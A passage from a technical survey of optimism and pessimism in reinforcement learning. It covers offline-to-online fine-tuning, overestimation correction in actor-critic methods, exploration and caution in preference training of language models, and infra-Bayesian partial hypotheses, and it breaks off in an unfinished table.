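Across 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods, and in one door-opening task it scored 2.5 times as high. When Ball and colleagues cut the data for the robotic hand to 22 human demonstrations, RLPD still beat earlier methods, but it made no progress without layer normalisation. These results, also from 2023, raised doubts that offline training helped at all. But an agent that starts from scratch performs badly at first, which may be unacceptable outside a simulator.

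### Warming up before learning

Zhou and colleagues' method, WSRL, keeps the trained policy and value estimates but discards the dataset. The agent first follows its offline policy unchanged for a warm-up of 5,000 steps. It then switches to an ordinary online algorithm, with no pessimistic penalty, and trains on the warm-up data and everything it collects afterwards. The warm-up gives the agent accurate observations of the states its policy visits, so the first updates depend less on pessimistic guesses.

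Performance still dipped at the start, but WSRL recovered quickly and did better than earlier methods that discarded the data. It generally matched or beat methods that kept the data, including Cal-QL and RLPD. In a further experiment without the warm-up, the agent learned less or its results varied much more. In another, with the warm-up but with Cal-QL in place of the ordinary algorithm afterward, it learned much more slowly. So pessimism can help produce a starting policy but then hold the agent back once it can check its estimates by acting.

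In a test with a real robot arm, the offline policy inserted a block into a frame in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of WSRL, including an 11-minute warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. A method based on RLPD succeeded in none after 50 minutes. This is a single task with a small dataset, but it shows how much time a trained starting policy can save when a robot practices in real time.

### Sampling policies by their chance of being best

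*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single rule for both the offline and online stages. The agent chooses each policy with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the data so far. This is called probability matching, and Thompson sampling does it by drawing at random from the posterior. The agent is likely to choose a policy that the data strongly support at once, but it still occasionally tries policies that the data barely cover.

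For linear Markov decision processes, they prove that the expected regret over T online steps is at most a constant times

√(N/C + T) − √(N/C),

ignoring logarithmic factors. N is the size of the dataset and C measures how poorly it covers the policies that might be best. The constant depends on the number of features and the length of an episode. If N/C is 10,000, this expression is 0.5 after 100 steps, 41 after 10,000 and 905 after a million. Without data, it would be 10, 100 and 1,000. The dataset therefore prevents large early losses, and the long-run rate is still √T. Hu and colleagues show that UCB lacks the early protection and that LCB's regret can grow in proportion to T.

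This guarantee holds only on average over the worlds possible under the agent's prior, whereas the limits for OTO hold whatever the true averages are. Hu and colleagues accept that no rule can escape the dilemma in the worst case. Thompson sampling also does not account for the horizon, so in the S-and-N example it may try N even when only one round remains.

In a simulated bandit problem, Thompson sampling did about as well as LCB early on and about as well as UCB later. Hu and colleagues also tried an agent that moved from pessimism to optimism on a fixed schedule, by gradually changing the bonus added to each arm. This agent did badly on every schedule they tried. OTO avoids a fixed schedule because its budget depends on what the agent observes.

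Computing an exact posterior over policies is impractical with neural networks. The practical version, BOORL, approximates one as follows.

1. Make several random subsamples of the dataset.
2. Train a policy and a value estimate on each, using a pessimistic offline algorithm.
3. At each online step, choose one of the policies at random, favouring those with higher estimated values in the present state.
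4. Continue to train all of them on an equal mixture of old and new data.

The choice in step 3 only roughly matches the probability of being best, because a high estimate is not the same as a high probability. But the variety among the policies still makes the agent explore. Over 200,000 online steps on 21 tasks, BOORL improved by a total of 698 points and Cal-QL by 392. BOORL finished ahead of RLPD on 14 of the tasks. These results date from 2024 and come from only five runs per task, so they are better evidence that the approach works than that it is the best available.

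### When to keep the data and when to drop pessimism

WSRL succeeds without keeping the dataset, while RLPD succeeds by continuing to train on it. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the better choice depends on whether the trained policy gets more or less reward than the average episode in the dataset. If the policy is better, fine-tuning should preserve it. If the data are better, as often happens when good demonstrations are available but rewards are rare, the agent should keep training on the data.

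They tested this with 21 datasets and three offline training methods, 63 combinations in all. For each combination, they compared the best method that preserved the policy with the best method that reused the data.

| Before fine-tuning | Combinations | Preserving the policy won | No clear difference | Reusing the data won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better than data | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
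| Data better than policy | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule predicted 45 of the 63 results, and the opposite approach won in only 3. The rule was little use when the policy and data were about equal, though the differences in those cases were mostly small. It also doesn't account for coverage. A dataset with a low average return may contain rare observations that the agent will need later, and Li and colleagues leave this for future work.

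The same experiments help show when an agent should drop pessimism. When the policy was better than the data, Li and colleagues compared a warm-up followed by ordinary learning with keeping the offline algorithm's penalties. The warm-up did better in 27 of 32 combinations. The penalties reduced the early drop in performance but also limited later improvement, and they did better only when the policy was already close to the best possible. When the data were better than the policy, erasing the trained network and starting again with the old data worked best in 13 of 23 combinations. In these cases, offline training had left the agent with little useful knowledge and had made it slower to learn.

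An agent can also drop the pessimistic value estimates and keep the policy. The method in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a new value function for the online stage before fine-tuning begins. In one set of experiments, this preparation took 25,000 of the 300,000 online steps.

When the dataset is no longer available, continuing to imitate past behaviour can harm learning. Many agents learn a model of the actions in the dataset and use it to keep their policy close to them. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) found that if this model keeps training on the agent's own recent actions, it soon forgets the dataset, and the agent's actions become less varied, which gives it less to learn from. Freezing the model at the end of offline training substantially improved results in seven groups of simulated tasks. The frozen model preserved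 the variety of the old data, while the value estimates continued to change. The restriction that protected the agent offline therefore also helped it explore online, but only if it stayed tied to the original data.

No method has proved best in every environment. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains several candidate policies offline with different algorithms and uses part of the online budget to find out which will perform best after fine-tuning. A candidate's initial score can be misleading, since a pessimistic policy may start well but improve little.

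## Pessimistic value estimates and optimistic action choice in deep reinforcement learning

Many deep reinforcement learning agents use pessimistic value estimates even when they learn online from the start and can collect as much data as they need. The pessimism counters the optimizer's curse, which arises because a neural network's value estimates contain errors.

Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the estimate for each is either 9 or 11 with equal probability. Neither estimate is biased. But at least one of them is 11 three times in four, so the higher estimate averages 10.5. In reinforcement learning, this bias can compound. An agent usually updates the value of an action towards

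reward + γ × (estimated value of the next action),

so an overestimate at one step raises the estimates for the steps before it. If every state has two such actions with fresh errors of this size, the average overestimate B satisfies B = γ(B + 0.5). With γ = 0.99, B is 49.5, about five times the true value.

Overestimation differs from the optimism of a UCB bonus, although it may also lead an agent to try something new. The bonus shrinks each time the agent tries an action, while overestimation depends on the network's errors. Trying an overrated action may not correct its value, because the update still uses an overestimated value for the next step.

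In robot control, an action is often a set of continuous joint forces, so the agent can't compare a short list of options. In actor-critic methods, a critic network estimates the value of actions and an actor network chooses them. Training moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this also leads to overestimated values under some basic assumptions. They confirmed it on two simulated robots by comparing the critic's estimates with the returns that the actor actually obtained.

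### Taking the smaller of two estimates

Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, which start from different random weights. Both learn towards the same target:

reward + γ × min(Q₁, Q₂).

Clipped double Q-learning values an action using the smaller of two critics' estimates. Suppose the critics in the example above make independent errors, and the actor picks the action that Q₁ rates higher. The estimated value of that action averages 10.5 using Q₁, 10 using Q₂, which is correct, and 9.75 using the smaller of the two.

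Using one critic to check the other gives estimates that are correct on average only if the critics' errors are independent, and they aren't, because both critics learn from the same data. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this method still left some overestimation. They preferred to risk underestimation because the actor avoids undervalued actions, so those errors spread less.

The table compares TD3 with and without the minimum. Each score is the average return late in training, across ten runs of a million steps each.

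| Simulated robot | With the minimum | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

Taking the minimum of the two value estimates was essential for the ant but made little difference for the half-cheetah. In another comparison, Fujimoto and colleagues added this step to an algorithm without TD3's other improvements, and the half-cheetah's score fell from 8,401 to 6,470.

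Taking the minimum can do harm by discouraging exploration. Suppose the critics value a familiar action at 5.0 and 5.2, and an unfamiliar one at 4 and 8. The familiar action has the higher minimum, 5.0 against 4, even though the unfamiliar one has the higher average, 6 against 5.1. The minimum of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them, so it penalises disagreement between the critics much as LCB penalises a wide interval.

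*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem "pessimistic underexploration". These agents add random variation to their actions, so they don't get stuck as completely as LCB does. But if the lower estimate has a false peak, the actor moves to it and reduces its variation, and then rarely tries the distant actions that would reveal the mistake. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another widely used algorithm that takes the minimum, rewards the actor for staying random. This keeps some variation, but the variation is as likely to move the agent back towards actions it has already tried as towards new ones.

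### Learning from a lower estimate and acting on an upper one

Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), the algorithm that Ciosek and colleagues propose, uses separate policies for learning and acting. The main policy and both critics learn from the lower estimate, as in SAC. A second policy collects the data, and it follows the upper estimate

average of the critics + β × (half the gap between them),

where β sets the level of optimism.

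In each state, OAC calculates which small change to the main policy's average action would raise the upper estimate fastest. It shifts the average in that direction and keeps the same amount of random variation. A limit δ on the difference between the main and shifted policies sets the size of the shift. With a single action dimension, the shift is √(2δ) standard deviations. OAC never uses the upper estimate in a training target, so the estimate affects learning only by changing which data the agent collects.

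Ciosek and colleagues tested OAC on five simulated robots. On the humanoid, the hardest of the five, OAC scored 5,033 and SAC scored 4,586, a significant gain of about 10%. OAC also did somewhat better on the ant and no better on the walker, while the half-cheetah results varied too much to rank the two algorithms.

To isolate the effect of optimism, they kept the shifted policy but made it follow the lower estimate. This version did worse on the humanoid, but only slightly worse or no worse on the other robots. Since the networks were the same size, the humanoid result is evidence that optimism itself helped. On the other robots, much of any benefit may have come from shifting towards highly rated actions, whichever estimate was used to rate them.

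*Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) objects that the limit δ keeps exploration close to a conservatively trained policy. Its method removes the limit and corrects the training for the resulting mismatch between the data and the main policy. But the limit also makes disastrous actions less likely and keeps the agent where OAC's upper estimate, a linear approximation, is roughly accurate.

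### Choosing the degree of optimism as a bandit problem

OAC always learns pessimistically. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the best attitude depends on the task and the stage of training. Their method, TOP, adjusts the estimates that the agent learns from. It uses

average of the critics + β × (gap between them)/√2,

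with β equal to either 0 or −1. With estimates of 4 and 8, these settings give 6 and about 3.2. The pessimistic setting is therefore a little harsher than the minimum. The optimistic one is only the plain average, which Moskovitz and colleagues count as optimistic because of overestimation.

TOP treats the two settings as the arms of a bandit problem:

1. At the start of an episode, it draws a setting at random, with probabilities based on each setting's past results.
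2. It trains the actor and critics with that setting for the whole episode.
3. It takes the change in total reward since the previous episode as the payoff, divides it by the probability of the chosen setting, and adds a multiple of the result to that setting's score.

Step 3 resembles the update in Exp3, an algorithm for adversarial bandits. TOP's critics also estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average, which could improve performance without any change in optimism. The table therefore includes a version of TD3 with the same kind of critic and no bandit. The scores are averages over ten runs of a million steps.

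| Simulated robot | TD3 | OAC | TD3 with distributional critics | TOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,349 | 5,003 | 5,899 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,566 | 11,723 | 11,170 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 2,896 | 3,392 | 3,688 |
| Walker | 4,412 | 4,786 | 4,560 | 5,111 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 4,761 | 5,642 | 6,336 |

The last two columns show that the bandit added between 9% and 18%. With β fixed, the optimistic setting did better on the half-cheetah and the pessimistic one did better on the hopper. TOP matched the better setting on each. On the ant, TOP grew more pessimistic until about halfway through training and then more optimistic.

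Moskovitz and colleagues also added TOP to an agent that learned six tasks from camera images, and its average score improved on every task. With TOP, the agent outscored every rival algorithm on five tasks after 500,000 steps, but on only one after 100,000 steps.

*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticises the bandit for getting only one piece of feedback per episode. In its experiments, moderate pessimism helped on walker and ant tasks, but the bandit failed to find that setting. Immediate improvements in reward did not seem to predict which setting would make learning more efficient overall. A bandit that rewards each setting for the next result can't credit a setting whose benefits arrive many episodes later. The paper's alternative estimates the bias after every training update and adjusts the pessimism to reduce that bias.

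### Learning several degrees together

*DROP* (Kobayashi, 2024) trains nine value estimates at once, ranging from pessimistic to optimistic, rather than choosing one degree of optimism at a time. The idea comes from studies of dopamine neurons, some of which respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones.

Write d for the surprise at a step, meaning the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the current estimate. An ordinary agent changes its estimate in proportion to d. Each of DROP's estimates instead changes in proportion to

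(e^(βd) − 1) / β,

with its own value of β. When β is 1, a surprise of +1 counts as 1.72 and a surprise of −1 as −0.63. When β is −1, the sizes are reversed. The actor learns from the median of the nine transformed surprises, so extreme estimates have little influence on it.

This optimism depends on how much the outcomes vary and, unlike UCB's, doesn't fade as the agent learns more. If an action pays 0 or 1 on a coin flip, its estimate settles at 0.62 when β is 1 and at 0.38 when β is −1, and further trials don't bring either estimate to the average payoff of 0.5.

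Kobayashi tested DROP on a hopper, a half-cheetah and an ant, each in two simulators, with 12 runs per method. Among the agents with a single value estimate, the optimistic one did well on a half-cheetah that tended to get stuck standing still, while the neutral and pessimistic ones did well on an ant that fell over easily. Only DROP did well on all six tasks. A version with the same nine degrees but a cruder rule, which used different learning rates for good and bad surprises, did poorly and was sometimes unstable.

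The cruder rule failed, so having nine estimates isn't enough by itself. But the neutral, optimistic and pessimistic agents each had one estimate, so the results don't separate the benefit of mixing attitudes from the benefit of having more estimates. An agent with nine neutral estimates would have been a better comparison. Kobayashi had also tuned the number and range of the estimates for DROP and gave the cruder rule the same settings.

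On three further tasks, DROP learned successfully, while SAC and a related algorithm, DSAC-T, learned quickly but got stuck on inferior policies. Kobayashi suggests that their pessimistic estimates caused this. However, the experiment didn't include SAC without the minimum, and SAC and DSAC-T used network and training settings taken largely from DROP, which may have suited them less well.

### Dropping the minimum

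If the minimum mainly corrects errors in the network, a better network might not need it. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues tested this in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) with an algorithm called BRO. Its critics have about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual number for SAC. Several forms of regularisation keep them stable, including layer normalisation, a penalty on large weights and periodic resets of all the networks. BRO learns from the average of its two critics instead of the minimum, and it explores with a separate optimistic policy, as OAC does.

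After a million steps, BRO reached over 80% of the maximum score on 33 of 40 simulated control tasks. A strong version of SAC, which made 32 updates per step, did so on 18. TD-MPC2, a leading algorithm that learns a model of its environment, needed about 2.5 times as many steps to match BRO on seven of the hardest tasks, which used simulated dogs and humanoids.

BRO changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell from its overall score how much optimism helps. Nauman and colleagues therefore altered one component at a time on ten of the tasks. Putting the minimum back was among the three most damaging changes, along with shrinking the critics and making only one update per step. Removing the optimistic exploration policy reduced performance by only about 10%, and with critics of 26 million parameters the policy no longer helped. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning without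 pessimism, and much less from acting optimistically. They also tried changing the degree of pessimism on a schedule, but this brought only marginal benefits that depended heavily on the task.

A larger network was not enough either, as SAC with the same type of critic reached only about 25% of the maximum score on these tasks, while BRO reached over 90%. Learning from the average is also risky with the wrong network. On the dog tasks, BRO had an average value estimate of 58 and a final return of 764. When Nauman and colleagues substituted an ordinary network without layer normalisation, the average estimate rose to about 120,000 and the return fell to 167. A third type of network kept the average estimate down to 154 but had a return of only 74, so controlling overestimation doesn't guarantee good learning.

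These results help explain why TD3 needed the minimum so much on the ant task. TD3 used small networks without layer normalisation, where errors could grow unchecked. Strong regularisation may remove most of this error, leaving the minimum little to correct while it still discourages the agent from trying unfamiliar actions.

The 2025 fine-tuning experiments by Li, Ni and colleagues also support dropping pessimism for agents that start with a good policy and can collect new data. The case is weaker for fixed datasets. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, suggests that normalisation and resets might replace the usual pessimistic corrections, but explains that an agent often needs pessimism when its data cover only some of the possible actions. Regularisation can stop a network from giving an unrecorded action an unrealistically high value, but the agent still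 has no data on what that action is worth.

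## Optimism and pessimism in training language models on preferences

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This learning is offline if the comparisons are fixed in advance, and online if people keep comparing the model's new answers. In both cases, the model is like an agent in a bandit problem where every possible answer to a prompt is an arm. The number of arms is vast, and the data leave out nearly all of them.

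### Reward models and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts from a reference model, which has already learned to imitate good answers. People compare pairs of its answers, and the developer fits a reward model r to their choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, answer a beats answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

so an answer with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to maximise

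average reward − β × (average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))),

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give answer y. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it grows as the trained model moves away from the reference. The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, uses this formula to train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

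A reward model is most accurate on answers similar to the ones people have compared. Training favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers that it overrates, so the optimizer's curse applies. Eventually the answers get worse while the estimated reward keeps rising, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in DPO and two related methods, for models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

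### One objective with two signs

UCB and LCB need confidence intervals, which are very hard to compute for a large neural network. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid them by choosing the reward function r that minimises

ℓ(r) − s·α·J*(r).

Here ℓ(r) measures how badly r fits the comparisons, and J*(r) is the highest value of the KL-penalised objective that any policy could reach if r were correct. The designer chooses a positive α and sets s to +1 online and −1 offline. Among reward functions that fit the data about equally well, the online version favours those with the highest J*(r), and the offline version favours those with the lowest.

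Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would raise J* without changing the fit. To prevent this, the method fixes the average reward of a chosen set of answers at zero.

Suppose the reference model gives a familiar answer, F, 90% of the time and an unfamiliar answer, U, 10% of the time. Nobody has compared them yet. F's reward is fixed at 0, U's could be anything from −1 to 1, and β is 0.5.

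| | Estimated reward of U | Probability that the trained model gives U |
|---|---|---|
| No extra term | Anything from −1 to 1 | 1.5% to 45% |
| Online, s = +1 | 1 | 45% |
| Offline, s = −1 | −1 | 1.5% |

Online, the model now gives U often, so people soon compare it with F. If α is 4, the estimate stays high after U loses one comparison but drops to −1 after a second loss. Enough evidence therefore outweighs the bonus, as it does in UCB. Offline, no new comparisons arrive, so the model keeps avoiding U.

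The method can also train the language model directly, as DPO does. The extra term then lowers the probability of the chosen familiar answers online and raises it offline.

Mei and colleagues prove that if rewards depend linearly on known features, online regret grows as √T, and the offline loss shrinks as 1/√N when the N comparisons cover the relevant answers well. They also show that the offline version is a softened maximin rule, in which a reward function counts for less the worse it fits the data.

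In an offline test on science questions, DPO's accuracy fell after 1,000 training steps, while the pessimistic version's did not. In the online test, a model with 7 billion parameters started with a win rate of 8.0% on a standard benchmark that adjusts for answer length. Repeated rounds of DPO raised this to at most 22.2%, and the optimistic version reached 22.5%, so the exploration term made almost no difference on this benchmark.

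### A stronger penalty on rare answers

The KL penalty is meant to keep the model near familiar answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). If training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm is only 6.9. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty that uses the ratio itself, which is 1,000 in this example. χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing ln(z) with z + ln(z), where z is the ratio.

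They illustrate the difference with four answers. Here is a version with 100 comparisons and β = 0.1.

| Answer | Reference model | True reward | Estimated reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 93% |
| Common, bad | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Rare, excellent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Rare, bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 2.9% |

There is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The reward model then has no data showing which one is excellent, and in this example it ranks them in the wrong order. DPO multiplies the probability of the overrated answer by about 120, while χPO multiplies it by about 6. A larger β makes DPO more cautious, but it also makes the policy more likely to give the common bad answer. Whatever the value of β, DPO gives the decent answer at most about 83% of the time.

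The average of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is also a coverage coefficient. It limits how much a reward model's error can grow as the policy moves away from the reference, so the chi-squared penalty is largest where the estimates are least reliable. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, whereas DPO needs good coverage of every policy it might learn. They also show that the pessimistic version of the sign-switching objective can fail to meet χPO's guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, an unrealistic assumption for language models.

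They tested χPO by training a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setup for DPO, and the difference there is not significant. χPO tolerates long training and a weak penalty much better than DPO, although it also got worse after four passes with β = 0.05. The experiment used a small model and only one task.

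### Choosing cautiously among sampled answers

Over-optimisation can happen without training. In Best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. Suppose half its answers are good and score 0.6, nearly all the rest are poor and score 0.2, and one in 1,000 is worthless but scores 1 because of a flaw in the reward model. Best-of-N returns a worthless answer 1% of the time with 10 samples, 63% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

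Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a pessimistic alternative:

1. Generate N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) equals β, a level of caution that the designer sets.
3. Go through sampled answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to max(0, score − λ), and return the first one accepted.

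With β = 0.1, the threshold in the example is about 0.40, and the rule never accepts a poor answer. It is three times as likely to accept a sampled worthless answer as a sampled good one, but worthless answers are 500 times rarer than good ones. The rule therefore returns a worthless answer only about 0.6% of the time, and drawing more samples does not raise this figure.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, this rule has the smallest worst-case loss possible for a given reward-model error and coverage, up to a constant factor. Best-of-N can't match it in general, even with the best choice of N.

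In the experiments, a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, generated up to 8,192 answers to each school mathematics question. With the weakest of four reward models, Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, Best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule raised it by 12.4%. Many differences across the tests were not statistically significant, and the pessimistic rule had an advantage because its β was tuned while N was fixed. Pessimism seems to help mainly when the reward model is poor.

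### Exploring beyond the reference model

Online training can correct a reward model's mistakes, but only for answers that the language model actually gives. Online DPO has no exploration bonus. It samples two answers from the current model, gets a comparison and retrains. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can be extremely slow when the KL penalty is weak. Even with only two possible answers, there is a reference model with which Online DPO may remain well below the optimum for

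½ · e^(1/(8β))

rounds. This is about 134,000 rounds when β is 0.01 and 36 billion when β is 0.005. The reference model in the proof so rarely gives the better answer that Online DPO may never see it.

Their algorithm, XPO, adds α times the sum of ln π(y) over answers sampled from the reference model to DPO's loss. Minimising the resulting loss makes those typical answers less likely, which leaves more probability for others. This loss is close to the online version of the sign-switching objective. XPO's guarantee does not require the reference model to cover good answers, and it avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β in the bound that Mei and colleagues proved. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO without deliberate exploration while using significantly less preference data.

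Exploration matters more when a model learns to solve problems through long chains of reasoning. A program can often check the final answer, so the reward may be reliable. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the intermediate steps usually receive no reward and that one early mistake can ruin the whole attempt. The model therefore has to find a complete correct solution before it can learn much.

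Researchers have tried several kinds of bonus. *CDE* (2025) rewards answers that the model finds surprising, and caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward so that novelty can't become the main goal. Among wrong answers, it gives confident ones a smaller bonus. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty at each step to encourage longer and deeper reasoning. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a set of answers for being accurate together and using different strategies. The last two methods both improved pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

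A bonus may be unnecessary if the model already varies its attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching for documents. One version received a bonus of 0.1 whenever it retrieved a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had found. The version without this bonus gained more new abilities. The untrained model already produced 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, so there was little room to add variety. The comparison is not quite fair because a hardware problem stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps.

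### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a KL penalty can make both optimism and pessimism unnecessary. Their algorithm fits a reward model to the comparisons and uses the best policy for that estimate, with no bonus or deduction for uncertainty. Its online regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. The number of comparisons it needs offline grows as 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable loss, while ordinary offline learning needs about 1/ε².

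If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty ensures that the best policy for any reward function gives each answer between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. With β = 1, for example, an answer with a reference probability of 10% never falls below about 3.7%. A greedy agent with this penalty therefore keeps trying every answer that the reference model gives, whereas an ordinary greedy agent can abandon an arm after one unlucky trial. The online algorithm also draws one answer in each pair from the reference model.

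The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors. In an ordinary bandit, a slight error can make the agent switch completely to a worse arm, so the loss can be as large as the error. With the penalty, a slight error moves the probabilities only slightly from their best values, and the loss is at most 1/β times the average squared error. If errors shrink as 1/√t, where t is the round, they add up to about 199 over 10,000 rounds, but their squares add up to about 10.

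These guarantees have a multiplying factor of at least e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1, 22,000 when β is 0.1, and 485 million when β is 0.05, the standard DPO setting in the summarisation experiment. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their algorithm needs this factor. Xie and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that some exponential factor is unavoidable for Online DPO. When the penalty is weak, an answer's probability can fall so low that the model practically never generates it.

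The result also depends on how regret is defined. Here it is the shortfall in the objective, which is reward minus the KL penalty, so a model gets no credit for finding an excellent answer if reaching it would take the model too far from the reference. The proofs assume that the set of candidate reward or preference models includes the true one. Offline, the data must also cover the reference model's answers. The proofs also assume that each prompt gets a single answer, so they don't extend to tasks with several rounds of interaction.

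The experiments used simulated problems with six possible answers and β = 1, which makes the penalty strong. Regret grew at about the same rate under greedy sampling and optimism, though the total was slightly higher under greedy sampling.

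## How infra-Bayesian agents get a reason to explore

Most of the guarantees described so far assume realizability, which means that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. In an ordinary bandit problem, for example, the agent assumes that each arm has a fixed average reward. Realizability is hard to defend for an agent in the physical world. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that an exact description of the world as a Markov decision process would need an astronomically large number of states. The physical world is also far more computationally complex than any agent inside it. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment.

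Other agents make the problem worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain set. A strategy that does well against everything in the set may have to lie outside it, and if Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. Finding a natural set of strategies that avoids this is the grain of truth problem, which is still open.

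A Bayesian agent without a true hypothesis can fail even on the parts of the world it could have predicted. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 podcast interview, Kosoy illustrates this with a sequence of bits in which the even bits follow a simple rule and the odd bits don't. Suppose 90% of the even bits and 80% of the odd bits are 1s. The agent has two hypotheses. The first is right about the even bits but expects only 20% of the odd bits to be 1s, while the second treats every bit as a fair coin flip. After 200 bits, the likelihood of the data is typically about 600 billion times higher under the second hypothesis. The agent then predicts the even bits as if they were coin flips, because the first hypothesis's errors on the odd bits outweigh its accuracy on the even ones.

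More hypotheses about the odd bits would help, unless the process that produces them is too complex for the agent to model. Another approach, used in the guarantee for Exp3, is to assume nothing about the environment and compare the agent with the best of a fixed set of strategies. Kosoy and Pathak note that such guarantees usually require far too much data in reinforcement learning.

### Partial hypotheses

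Infra-Bayesianism instead lets a hypothesis cover only part of the environment. A partial hypothesis about the bits could specify that 90% of the even bits are 1s and place no constraint on the odd bits, so no pattern in the odd bits could count against it.

For a bandit problem, Kosoy and Pathak write a partial hypothesis h as a credal set h(x) for each arm x. In each round, the agent picks an arm, an imagined opponent picks any distribution from that arm's credal set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. The average reward that arm x guarantees is

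v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of the expected reward of x under P,

and the maximin value of the hypothesis is

V_h = max over x of v_h(x).

The opponent may choose differently each round and may respond to the agent's past actions. The hypothesis is true as long as every choice stays within the credal sets, so the environment doesn't need to be stable.

Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities work fairly well for describing its own movements and the objects it handles. The people in the house are harder to predict, and they may change their behaviour because of something the robot did earlier. A partial hypothesis can use precise probabilities for the objects and a set of probabilities for the people.

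### Mixture and union

An agent usually has several partial hypotheses and has to combine them. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm B gives a reward of either 1 or 0. Under hypothesis H1, B's average reward is between 0.7 and 0.9. Under H2, it is between 0.1 and 0.3. Both hypotheses allow the average to change from round to round within its range.

Write V₁(π) for the lowest expected total that policy π could earn if H1 is true, and V₂(π) for the same figure under H2. A union takes the worst case over both hypotheses:

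min( V₁(π), V₂(π) ).

A mixture gives the hypotheses prior weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1, and averages the two worst cases:

w₁·V₁(π) + w₂·V₂(π).

The table compares three policies. The second tries B 20 times, then commits to B if more than 10 trials succeed and to A otherwise.

| Policy | Guaranteed under H1 | Guaranteed under H2 | Union | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
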